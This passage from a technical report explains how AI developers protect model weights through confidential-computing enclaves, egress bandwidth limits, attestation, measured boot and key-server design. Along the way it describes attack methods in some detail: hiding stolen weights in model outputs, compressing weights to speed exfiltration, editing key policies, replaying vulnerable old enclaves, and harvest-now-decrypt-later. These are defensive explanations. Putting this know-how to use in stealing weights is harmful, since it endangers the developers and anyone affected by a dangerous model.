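Anthropic's claim covers only confidentiality. An intruder on the untrusted side could still discard requests or send prompts to the model, and with enough answers could train another model to imitate it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a model owner also needs defences against people who try to reconstruct the weights or architecture from the deployed model, and the loader does not supply these. The claim is narrower for prompts than for weights, because the API server reads prompts outside the loader. The whole claim assumes that the hypervisor isolates the loader.

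### The channel that has to stay open

The operator can cut almost every connection between the loader and the outside world, but customers still have to receive their answers. An attacker who takes control of the loader, or gets a harmful program past the reviewers, could use those answers to carry the weights out.

A rough calculation shows how much an answer can carry. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can convey at most:

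log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, or about 2 bytes

The example model has 2 bytes per parameter, so stealing it this way would take about one token per parameter, or a trillion tokens. The answers would be gibberish that an ordinary customer would complain about, but a thief with a customer account would save them. The thief could also hide the data in sensible text, for instance by having the loader choose between two equally good words according to the next bit of the file. Each token would then carry much less data, so the theft would take much longer.

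Filtering the text for stolen weights would be difficult, because encrypted or well-disguised data has no obvious pattern. Checking the amount of data is much easier. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt pointed out that a large model takes a lot of bandwidth to send, unlike most secrets, such as passwords or private emails. If the operator limits how much data can leave the inference servers, even a thief who completely controls those servers might be unable to get the weights out.

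For the example model, with a limit of 1 megabyte (MB) per second:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 23 days

The limit applies only to outgoing data, so it does not slow model loading. It also leaves considerable room for real answers, since 1 MB per second is roughly 167,000 English words per second at about 6 bytes per word.

However, the thief would need all of that capacity for 23 days, and customers would be using part of it. If the security team notices the extra traffic after one day, the thief has at most 86.4 GB, a little over 4% of the file. The thief could use only a tenth of the limit to avoid attention, but the theft would then take 231 days, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

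### How low the limit can go

The operator cannot set the limit below the amount of data it needs to send customers. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg calls this the main challenge and proposes compressing the answers before sending them. If compression made them ten times smaller, the operator could set the limit ten times lower, and the 23 days would become 231.

The number of servers matters just as much. Suppose one server produces 10,000 words per second for all its users together. It needs about 60 kilobytes per second, and at that rate the 2 TB would take more than a year to leave. But a large developer runs many copies of the same model. With 1,000 such servers, a thief who controlled all of them could take a different thousandth of the file from each:

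2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (1,000 × 60,000 bytes per second) ≈ 33,000 seconds, or about 9 hours

A separate limit for each server helps most against an intruder who has reached only a few of them. If an intruder has taken over the whole system, the operator has to watch the total across all servers. A flaw in the loader is a particular concern because every server runs the same loader, so the same attack may work on all of them.

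The thief can also compress the weights. At 1 byte per parameter, the file is half as large and takes under 12 days to transfer at 1 MB per second. A thief can compress further than an operator would, because a thief can accept weeks of unpacking and a restored model slightly worse than the original. If the thief made the file 16 times smaller, the transfer would take about a day and a half instead of 23 days.

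The operator also has to decide where to enforce the bandwidth limit. In its June 2025 post, Anthropic suggested adding bandwidth limits at the level of the loader, for the servers that hold readable weights. If the loader's own code enforced the limit, an attacker who took over the loader could switch the limit off. A separate network device would keep enforcing it, and could be very simple because it only has to count bytes.

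Protection must also cover every route by which the weights could leave. A thief who cannot send the weights over the internet might copy them to a cloud storage account and download them from there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists technical controls that stop anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic also separates networks of different sensitivity, which makes it harder for an intruder to move from a less protected machine to one that holds weights.

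### Anthropic's limits since May 2025

Anthropic began limiting outgoing traffic before it published the loader design. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including "preliminary" controls on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Most of the other new security measures followed established practice, but Anthropic called the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

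The report explains the purpose of the limits but doesn't give a rate. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had compromised much of the system would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. That wording suggests the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. Setting them had already improved Anthropic's ability to detect attacks, because it first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving the limits.

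These safeguards were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and similar groups. Anthropic excluded from their scope state attackers who target it specifically, as well as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The loader is partly meant to defend against stronger attackers like these. In June 2025, Anthropic still described bandwidth limits at the loader as something it might add later.

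The May 2025 report also raised the possibility of moving the weights to air-gapped networks, which are cut off from outside networks, and called the bandwidth limits a step in that direction. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans, records that in April 2026 the company chose to build a small prototype of its work under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks. A month later, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by 19 October 2026 it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and it planned to put inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little work into the matching physical security. Any isolated system that serves customers will still need a way to send answers out.

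Confidential computing received less attention in these plans. In February 2026, Anthropic's candidates for ambitious research projects included a study of whether it could use the technology throughout model development, but it chose two other projects in April. Neither the trusted loader nor the bandwidth limits appear in the roadmap's update log, which runs to October. Anthropic withholds some details from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, so the omission does not show that it has abandoned either one.

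Anthropic's other chosen project, "inference verification", could eventually help with the output channel. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Its stated aim is to detect an attacker who has secretly modified a model. A sufficiently strict check could also expose a loader that was hiding stolen data in the answers, because the altered tokens would differ from those the model should have produced. Rinberg and several colleagues have studied verification for this second purpose, and Rinberg presents it as an addition to upload limits. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, and by October 2026 it had found one rare, harmless fault through the signatures.

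## How the designs prove which code is running

Anthropic's confidentiality claim holds only if the server is really running the trusted loader, so somebody has to check this from a distance. The proof follows the code from the engineers who write it to the machine that runs it:

1. Engineers write source code, and other people review it.
2. A build server turns the source into a binary, the file of instructions that a processor runs, and packs it into an image with everything else the enclave needs.
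3. The build server signs the image or records the measurement it should have.
4. A server loads the image and sends an attestation, and the key server compares the measurement with the approved value.

The hardware can identify only the image that a server loaded. Whether that image came from the reviewed code depends on how the developer built the image.

### Review and signing

Anthropic's build server signs code that several engineers have reviewed. The attestation shows that the loader's machine is running this signed code with debugging disabled.

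This is close to what RAND's 2024 report requires of enclave code at its two highest security levels. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize the requirements, the developer must specify the code in advance, audit it and sign it. The audit must show that the code doesn't leak the weights and uses them directly only where the model's work requires it.

Signatures are more flexible than measurements, which each identify one exact file, so that every new version needs a new approved value. Because signatures can approve any number of files, Anthropic's engineers can send the accelerator a new program without changing the loader. But anyone who gains control of the signing server can also get a harmful program approved.

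Requiring several reviewers protects against one careless or dishonest engineer, as long as the approvals come from different people. In October 2026 an attacker got around such a rule at LiteLLM, a company whose open-source software passes requests to language models. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an engineer normally had to start each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office had to approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers release a version. The attacker had stolen two engineers' login tokens, and used one to start a release and the other to approve it.

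The attacker had also redirected the release system to a lookalike copy of the code, stored under the name "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. PyPI, the public package repository, quarantined it an hour and 45 minutes later. A key server that accepted any image with a valid signature would be vulnerable to the same attack, although LiteLLM's own product is not an enclave.

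### Source code that every party can read

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the model owner, the service provider and the customer must all be able to audit the source code, because these parties don't trust each other.

One approach is shared source, in which the model owner and the service provider jointly own and inspect the code. The customer does not inspect the code and has to rely on the service provider to look for anything in it that would expose prompts.

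The alternative is open-source code, which the model owner and service provider can maintain, or a separate project can. A hospital could then read the code to check what happens to a patient's record, but few hospitals employ people who could do this well. Most would rely on a hired auditor or assume that somebody else had checked. Publishing the code also helps attackers find bugs, but the reference design already assumes that they can get the image and reverse-engineer it.

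Anthropic has published little that outsiders can audit. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system for confidential inference, points out that Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* is a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

### Matching the binary to the source

An audit of the source code is useful only if the binary was built from that code. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a hacker took over a developer's account and replaced the downloadable files of a command-line tool from the cloud company OVHcloud with a program that steals secrets. Someone who had read only the tool's source code could have missed the swap. The malware in the LiteLLM release was hidden in a similar way. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) describe it as compiled, meaning it was no longer in a form people can easily read.

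Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three ways to achieve what they call binary assurance.

The strongest way to verify an enclave image is a reproducible build, which always produces an identical file from the same source. One party builds the image and publishes it. The others build it on their own machines, compare their results with the published file, and then delete their copies.

Ordinary build software often fails this test for harmless reasons. For example, it may write the current time into the file, so builds of the same program at 10:00 and 10:05 have different hashes. Compiling the program, making the container image, and packaging that image for the enclave all have to be reproducible, because the problem can occur at each step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention Bazel, a build tool that can produce reproducible builds for enclaves on Google's cloud.

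Large companies have found reproducible builds difficult or have not made them a priority. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, around the end of 2025 neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for its private cloud components, and Google had published no source code. Google had instead released a summary of an audit by the security company NCC, so the public had to trust the auditor.

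Without a reproducible build, an auditor can use binary analysis tools such as BinDiff to check whether the compiled file matches the source. This takes skill and leaves room for error. Compilers rearrange code to make it faster, so the auditor has to explain many harmless differences while looking for a harmful one, which might be as small as a reversed comparison in a length check. The auditor also has to repeat the work for every release.

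The remaining option is to use a binary that an independent company or open-source project has already built and checked. This saves the parties most of the work, but they have to trust the company or project to be honest and to keep its accounts secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that users must make sure the published assurances are legitimate and verifiable, especially when they come from an open-source community.

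### A build that satisfies only one party

Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that if one party owns and controls the build, the others lose their assurance, even when no attacker has touched the build server. If the service provider builds the enclave, the model owner can't be sure that the enclave won't reveal the weights. If the model owner builds it, the service provider and the customer can't be sure that it won't reveal the prompts.

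Anthropic's own arrangement falls into the second case.

| | Anthropic's arrangement | Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the source? | Several engineers | Every party can audit it |
| Who builds the program? | Anthropic's build server | Any party, if the others can check the result |
| What links the binary to the source? | The build server's signature | A reproducible build, binary analysis or a pre-assured binary |
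| Who can rely on the result without trusting Anthropic? | Nobody outside Anthropic | Every party that does the checks |

Anthropic's arrangement makes sense for weights, because Anthropic owns them, knows which code it reviewed, and mainly needs to stop an intruder or a single employee from substituting other code.

For prompts, attestation proves much less. If the build server added a line that copied each prompt into a log, and Anthropic approved the new measurement, the attestation would be genuine, the measurement would match, and the key server would release the key. A hospital checking the same attestation would see a correctly signed hash but have no way to find out that the program keeps a copy of the prompts. A public log of enclave code, such as Apple, Google and Meta use, would give the hospital a list to compare the hash with, but the hospital would still need to know what the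 listed program does.

Anthropic seems to have been aware of this gap. It wrote that it was exploring having other parties validate the trusted code, which it said could provide stronger assurances of confidentiality. It has not said who those parties would be or whether they could rebuild the code themselves.

OpenAI's Private Inference needs to prove to customers which code is running, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the system to compare it with other designs. In the abstract of the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the challenges of such systems. Each update changes the measurement, so someone has to examine the new version before customers have reason to trust it.

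### Code and tools from outside

Reviewers have to worry about the tools that build the image as well as the outside libraries in it. A compromised compiler can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, which showed that tools for building enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have added malware to them. Malware can also get into a saved template of a build machine, and then into every machine made from it.

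Attackers already target build systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that steals login tokens from the memory of automated build machines on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and uses them to publish altered packages that pass automated trust checks. LiteLLM had also suffered an attack in March 2026, seven months before the one described above. The company said in its *Security Update* that the March attack might be linked to the compromise of Trivy, a tool developers use to scan their software for security problems.

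Reproducible builds protect against some of these attacks. If the model owner, the cloud provider and a customer each build the image on separate machines, an attacker who controls one build server will produce an image that doesn't match the others. But if all of them download the same poisoned library or compiler, they will all build the same poisoned image, and the hashes will match.

### Measured boot and the chain of hashes

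The server has to prove that it loaded the image and nothing else. Anthropic's design gets this proof from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements and signs reports of them.

A TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). While the machine starts, software can't simply write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only ask the TPM to "extend" the register with a new measurement. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, the TPM joins the measurement to the register's old value and stores the hash of the two:

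new value = hash(old value, measurement)

In a measured boot, each piece of software measures the next one and extends a register before running it. Take a start-up with three stages: the firmware (the first software a machine runs), the boot loader that finds the operating system, and an image containing the operating system and Anthropic's trusted loader. If their measurements are *F*, *B* and *L*, and the register starts at 0, the final value is:

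hash(hash(hash(0, *F*), *B*), *L*)

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this simplified version multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. In the second case, an attacker has altered the boot loader, which changes its measurement from 538 to 539.

| Stage | Original measurement | Register | Measurement after the attack | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
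| Firmware | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Boot loader | 538 | 036 | 539 | 037 |
| Operating system and trusted loader | 907 | 159 | 907 | 166 |

The last stage is identical in both cases, but the final value is 166 instead of 159, so the key server does not release the key. The order of the stages also affects the final value. If the unaltered boot loader and the last image swapped places, the register would end at 373.

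The altered boot loader has one more chance to cheat, because it measures the next stage. With the toy hash, it could report 900 instead of 907 and bring the register back to 159:

7 × 37 + 900 = 1,159, which ends in 159

A real cryptographic hash prevents this because nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software therefore cannot remove a measurement once the TPM has recorded it. The firmware measured the altered boot loader before running it, so the register already held the evidence when the attacker's code started.

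A wrong final value shows that something changed, but not what. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log, a list of everything it measured. The checker can recalculate the final value from this log and compare it with the one the TPM signed. *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, describes how the checker compares the log and the registers with a reference integrity manifest, a list of expected values from the manufacturer. NVIDIA uses the same kind of manifest for the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements. So even a customer who rebuilt the whole loader would still have to rely on the hardware manufacturers' expected values for the firmware.

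The firmware at the start of the chain is the hardest part to check because no earlier software has measured it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in October on a 16-year-old bug in EDK II, the code on which nearly every firmware vendor builds. An attacker who knew a machine's exact firmware version and could send it data while it booted over a network could run code before the usual start-up protections took effect. The firmware file would be genuine and have the expected hash, but the attacker's code would be running when the machine measured its later stages, and could potentially report the approved measurements while loading something else.

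### Debug mode

Engineers often develop an enclave in debug mode, which leaves debugging tools enabled that an attacker could also use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably decrypt them outside the enclave.

The key server therefore has to check the enclave's settings as well as its code. Measured boot can cover some of these settings. systemd, the software that starts many Linux systems, measures its boot loader's configuration file and the options passed to the Linux kernel. If an operator adds an option that opens a debugging console, the hash changes even though every program is the same.

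However, a measured setting is only useful if somebody knows what it does. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of companies that sell confidential inference, found a serious problem at the provider RedPill in May 2026. Every model in one of RedPill's ranges started from a development image that let the operator log in remotely. The script that allowed this was part of the measured start-up, so the attestation covered it accurately. The reviewer concluded that no check in the customer's software could fix this.

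Checking the settings is also useful only if the hardware enforces them. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers turned on debugging in an AMD-protected virtual machine whose settings disabled it, and gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one.

### What a correct attestation leaves open

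Code can pass attestation and still have flaws. Even the Linux kernel, the widely reviewed core of the operating system inside many enclaves, contains many. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to search the kernel for bugs in mid-October 2026. The search cost about $1.2 million and produced 948 working ways for a program with ordinary privileges to take full control of a desktop Linux system. An attacker would first need to run some code on the machine, and a stripped-down enclave would contain fewer of the vulnerable parts. But a mistake in how the loader reads incoming messages could let an attacker run that code, and a kernel bug could then give them full control.

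Fixing such bugs creates work for everyone who checks measurements. During the ten days of OpenAI's search, other contributors patched more than 100 further kernel bugs of the same type. After each patch, the auditors have to examine the new image, and the key server has to stop releasing keys to the old one. An operator who delays the update keeps running code that has publicly known flaws but still passes attestation.

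Attestation also provides little evidence of what happens after start-up. NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event that happens before the machine receives any secrets. If an attacker later exploits a bug and runs code in the enclave's memory, the image on disk stays the same. A second attestation might not reveal the attack, because the start-up measurements would still be correct.

A customer can check a genuine enclave and still send the prompt to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. The protocol checks which software is running but not which server the customer has reached. An attacker with a compromised machine could relay a legitimate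 server's attestation and receive the customer's data. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp users.

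## Who holds the keys that decrypt the weights

The key server checks whether an attestation is good enough, so whoever controls the server decides who can read the weights. An attacker who can send it commands doesn't need to forge a measurement or break into an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the server should release a key, and they compare three places to run the server.

### The key-release protocol

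Key servers commonly use envelope encryption. The model owner encrypts the 2 TB of weights with a data key, and the key server encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a wrapping key that never leaves the server. The owner stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights and deletes the unwrapped copy.

This way the key server handles 32 bytes instead of 2 TB. The owner can also give each model its own data key and replace the wrapping key without re-encrypting the weights.

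To load the model, the enclave sends its attestation and the wrapped data key to the key server. All of the enclave's messages pass through the host, which an attacker may control.

1. The enclave generates its temporary key pair, and the host sees neither key.
2. The hardware signs the attestation, which includes the public key. The host may read it, but if the host swapped in its own public key, the signature would no longer be valid.
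3. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key server and sends the attestation and the wrapped data key. The host sees the server's address and the size and timing of the messages. It may already have a copy of the wrapped key from storage, but cannot unwrap it.
4. The key server checks the attestation, unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key, all out of the host's sight.
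5. The key server sends the result back through the host. If the host managed to break the connection's encryption, it would find a second layer that only the temporary private key can remove.
6. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights. The host sees only encrypted data go in.

Recording the exchange and replaying it later doesn't help the host. If the host sends the key server an old attestation, the server encrypts its reply with the old public key, and the matching private key was lost when the enclave that held it shut down.

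A host that could impersonate the key server would be more dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this could happen if the enclave fails to check the server's certificate properly. The host still could not unwrap the data key, but it could send the enclave a key it chose and a file encrypted under that key. The enclave would then load a model that the owner never approved.

The key server briefly holds the unencrypted data key in step 4, so anyone who controls the server and has a copy of the encrypted file can decrypt the weights.

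A good key server never gives out the wrapping key and accepts only a few commands, such as "decrypt". A thief therefore needs permission to use that command, and the server's access policy determines who has it. Ideally the policy allows only approved enclaves to decrypt, but somebody has to be able to change it when engineers release a new enclave.

### Three places to run the key server

| Key server | Who could decrypt the weights | What the model owner has to build | How it can fail |
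|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The cloud provider, and anyone who can edit the access policy | Little beyond the policy | A stolen administrator account, a careless rule, or a break-in at the provider |
| A server run by the model owner | The owner's administrators, and anyone who takes over the server | The server, its key protection, the attestation checks and a secure connection | A bug in the checks, or a break-in at the owner |
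| A service inside the enclave | Only code running in the enclave | The key service, and a way to keep the key through restarts | A bug in the enclave, or permanent loss of the key |

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, because some of these services can already recognise an enclave's attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use Amazon's cloud to show how this option can fail. An attacker who steals the model owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identify which key in Amazon's key service protects them. The attacker can then gain permission to decrypt with one edit to the access policy, have the service unwrap the data key, and decrypt the weights on another machine.

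The attacker in this example copies the weights from the storage bucket and never accesses the enclave. Working hardware isolation, genuine attestations and a bug-free loader therefore don't prevent the theft, and neither does a bandwidth limit on the inference servers.

The people who can edit the policy are therefore as important as the people and programs that can decrypt. An attacker could trick one of them into giving up a password, infect their computer, find a leaked login token, or recruit them. The model owner could require two people to approve each change. RAND's protections for sensitive operations include approval by several people from its third security level upward. But requiring approval wouldn't stop an attacker who had broken into the cloud provider.

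Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that keeping the decryption keys in a cloud provider's key service undermines the assurance that the provider cannot read the weights, because the provider has physical access to the machines and could bypass the policy that protects the keys. They reach the same conclusion about any key server that someone other than the model owner controls, if only software rules protect the keys.

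Providers can restrict what their own staff can do. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its operators cannot access customers' data on them, and the security company NCC Group reviewed that claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders have difficulty verifying such restrictions. A model owner would need the same assurance about the key service and the administration tools that change its policies.

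Alternatively, the model owner can run a key server on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That is true if the attacker has only the cloud account, but an attacker who took over the owner's server could change its rules directly.

The owner also has to protect the wrapping key and secure a connection that may cross the internet, which the cloud provider would otherwise do. Checking attestations correctly is difficult too. For example, a key server might verify that the signature on an attestation is mathematically valid without checking that the signing key belongs to the hardware manufacturer. An attacker could then sign a false attestation with their own key and receive the data key.

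NVIDIA's reference design uses an external key server and treats the host, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. It is meant for cases such as a hospital running another company's private model on the hospital's own machines, where the model's owner would not want the hospital's administrators to be able to edit the key server's policy.

### A key server inside the enclave

The key server can also run inside the enclave that runs the model. The enclave generates the wrapping key, which never leaves it, so no administrator at the cloud provider or the model owner can use the key from outside.

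Keeping the key in an enclave is difficult because the enclave's memory is erased when it restarts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some current enclaves have neither permanent storage nor a confidential source of random numbers that would let them generate the same key again. One workaround is an enclave that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, but this creates other engineering problems. If a power cut erased the only copy of the key, even the owner of the weights could not decrypt them.

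Several enclaves could hold the key and pass it to replacements after checking their attestations, but somebody has to decide which replacements qualify. If an enclave gives the key only to exact copies of itself, engineers can never fix a bug in its code. If it gives the key to any version the developer has signed, whoever controls the signing server can obtain the key by signing a harmful version.

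Keeping the key inside the enclave is also of little use if unencrypted weights remain elsewhere. Training normally leaves the weights unencrypted on the developer's storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The developer can secure the training machines as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights after encrypting them, or it can train the model inside an enclave too.

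Despite these difficulties, Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this arrangement. By their account, RAND calls for the enclave to generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, which rules out both the cloud provider's key management service and an ordinary server run by the model owner. RAND's requirements for its second level are much easier to meet and include 256-bit encryption and a key management system, such as those that cloud providers offer.

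RAND's fifth level also includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which bars any alternative way to retrieve a key. A developer that followed it would have no backup key, so it could lose a model through an ordinary failure. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level, and that confidential computing was not ready for production use.

### Anthropic's key server and OpenAI's named GPUs

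Anthropic gives its key server the same basic job, but its 2025 post does not say where the server runs or who can change its rules. Anthropic already relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, so if the key server used a provider's key service, Anthropic would be trusting that provider with the keys as well.

Anthropic was exploring a system in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. It said this could provide stronger assurances of confidentiality "for each piece of data". The developer might control the keys to its weights, for example, while a customer controls the keys to its own prompts.

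Independent servers could also share control of the data key that decrypts the weights, although Anthropic does not describe such a scheme. Suppose the key were a single digit, 7. Anthropic's server could hold a randomly chosen 4 and an auditor's server could hold 3. The enclave would get one digit from each server, add them, and keep only the last digit of the sum. The auditor could not work out the key from its 3, because Anthropic's digit could be anything from 0 to 9. The same method works for a 256-bit key, so a thief who stole one administrator's account could not use it to decrypt the weights.

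When every server has to take part, a single failure or refusal can stop the model from starting. Each party would also have to examine new versions of the loader before its server approved them. OpenAI mentions a more flexible method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, as a way to protect the master keys of certificate authorities. It can, for example, divide a key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it.

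Sharing the key would not stop Anthropic as a company from reading its own weights, since it trained the model and had them in readable form. Sharing it would mainly protect against a single stolen account or a dishonest employee.

OpenAI's 2024 idea of encrypting weights to particular GPUs could work without a key server at loading time, because each chip would hold its own private key. The owner would encrypt the weights with a data key, wrap that key separately for each chip, and store the wrapped copies beside the weights. At 100 bytes each, the copies for 10,000 GPUs would take up only 1 MB.

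But to replace failed GPUs, somebody would still have to keep the data key or a way to recover it, and OpenAI did not say who. Withdrawing access would also be harder than with a key server, which can refuse a machine's next request. A stolen GPU could keep decrypting any copy of the weights that came with a key wrapped for it. The owner would have to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key and delete every old copy within reach.

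### Recording and limiting key releases

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the model owner to log every weight decryption that uses the key server. Each enclave needs the data key only when it loads the model, so requests are normally few and fairly predictable. If 1,000 servers each restart once a week, the key server should release the key about 143 times a day. A release that doesn't match a server restart would deserve immediate attention.

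A log only helps after a key has been released, though, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only one release to decrypt them. The thief may also try to erase the evidence, which could be easy with a stolen administrator account. RAND's second security level requires a log that people can add to but not edit, and its fourth adds hardware protection for the log.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline, or "cold", by default. The owner would connect it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. The weights have to be on running servers, but the wrapping key can stay offline while those servers work, which recovers some of the safety of the offline keys that OpenAI contrasted with model weights in 2024.

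If the owner connected the key server for one hour a week, an attacker could reach it about 0.6% of the time. But a server that crashed just after that hour might wait almost a week to load the model again. A public service that constantly starts new servers could hardly work this way, which is probably why Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this approach for models with strictly controlled access. Connecting the key server automatically would shorten the wait, but an attacker might then find a way to trigger the connection.

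### Old enclaves that keep their access

The key server's policy also has to change when engineers retire an enclave. Suppose version 12 of the loader has a bug that lets an attacker run code inside it. If the engineers fix the bug in version 13 and install it everywhere, but forget to remove version 12 from the list of approved measurements, the key server will still release keys to version 12. An attacker who can start the old version could then use the bug to steal them.

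An attacker who saved a copy of an old enclave version with a security bug can start it on genuine hardware. If that version's measurement is still on the approved list, the key server accepts the attestation and releases the data key. The attacker then uses the bug to take control of the enclave and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and warn that the results could be devastating.

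Updating every server is not enough, because the attacker doesn't need to find one that still runs the old version. The developer can't keep the old version secret either, because the design assumes outsiders can obtain the enclave's program.

Removing version 12 from the list is simple, but the timing can be awkward. If the owner removes it before version 13 is ready, any server that restarts in the meantime cannot load the model. If the owner waits, the key server keeps giving keys to an enclave with a known bug, which the attacker can use until version 13 is in place.

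A loader's signature remains valid after that version is withdrawn, so a key server that approves loaders by their signatures must also check a list of withdrawn versions or refuse any version below a minimum number. Anthropic does not describe how its key server would do this.

Even a quick policy change cannot take back a key that the server has already released. If an attacker might have used version 12 before the owner removed it, the owner should assume the data key is no longer secret and re-encrypt the weights with a new one. This protects the new copies, but the old key can still decrypt any copy the attacker has already taken.

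### Stealing the encrypted weights first

Because the weights are encrypted, Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the owner to keep them in less secure storage than the enclave. A thief who copies the weights can't read them, but can keep them and wait for a chance to get the key. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

This changes how useful a bandwidth limit is. Sending the example model out through a limit of 1 MB per second takes about 23 days, but the data key is only 32 bytes:

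32 bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 32 microseconds

The thief can copy the encrypted file from storage, where the inference servers' limit does not apply. Copying the 2 TB at 1 GB per second would take about 33 minutes. The thief would then need only the 32-byte key to decrypt the weights.

According to RAND, side-channel attacks, which exploit indirect signals such as a chip's power use, can reveal a key that decrypts a model's weights. Many specialists consider it infeasible to extract a whole model this way because the weights are so large. Because the key is small, it is easier to guard than the weights but also much easier to smuggle out.

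Once every current model has a data key wrapped with the new wrapping key, the owner has to destroy the old wrapping key and any backups of it. A thief who took the encrypted weights probably also took the wrapped data key stored beside them, and the old wrapping key can still unwrap that data key.

A thief might also wait for better ways to break encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention advances in mathematics, more computing power and quantum computers. Quantum computers threaten common forms of public-key encryption much more than they threaten AES, the standard cipher for encrypting files, so the key server's reply to the enclave could be easier to break than the 2 TB file. If the enclave used an older public-key method, a host that recorded the reply might one day recover the data key from it.

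By then the developer may have replaced the model with a better one, which would reduce the stolen copy's commercial value. But if the developer protected the model because it could help someone build a weapon, the old copy might still be dangerous.

### How much data one key can encrypt

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against using the same key too often, for two reasons. Anyone who steals the key can read everything it encrypted. Encryption methods also have limits on how much data one key can safely handle, and model weights are large enough for those limits to matter in practice.

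One of the encryption methods that Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention is AES-GCM. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency responsible for encryption standards, published the specification for GCM in November 2007 (NIST, 2007). GCM combines the key with a nonce, a number that the system must never use twice with the same key, to produce a long stream of random-looking bits. It encrypts the data by mixing it with this stream. It also calculates a tag, which is used to detect whether anyone has altered the result.

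NIST limits a single message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits:

(2³⁹ − 256) ÷ 8 = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or just under 64 GiB

A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte. The example model is much larger than one message can be:

2 × 10¹² ÷ 68,719,476,704 ≈ 29.1

The owner therefore has to split the weights into at least 30 messages, each with its own nonce. In practice the pieces would probably be much smaller, because the loader should not use any part of a message until it has checked the tag. With 64 GiB pieces, it would have to process 64 GiB before sending anything to the accelerator.

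Suppose the owner chooses pieces of 1 MiB, which is 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 bytes:

2 × 10¹² ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 1.91 million pieces

If the system picks nonces at random, NIST allows at most 2³² encryptions with one key, or about 4.3 billion:

4.29 billion ÷ 1.91 million ≈ 2,250

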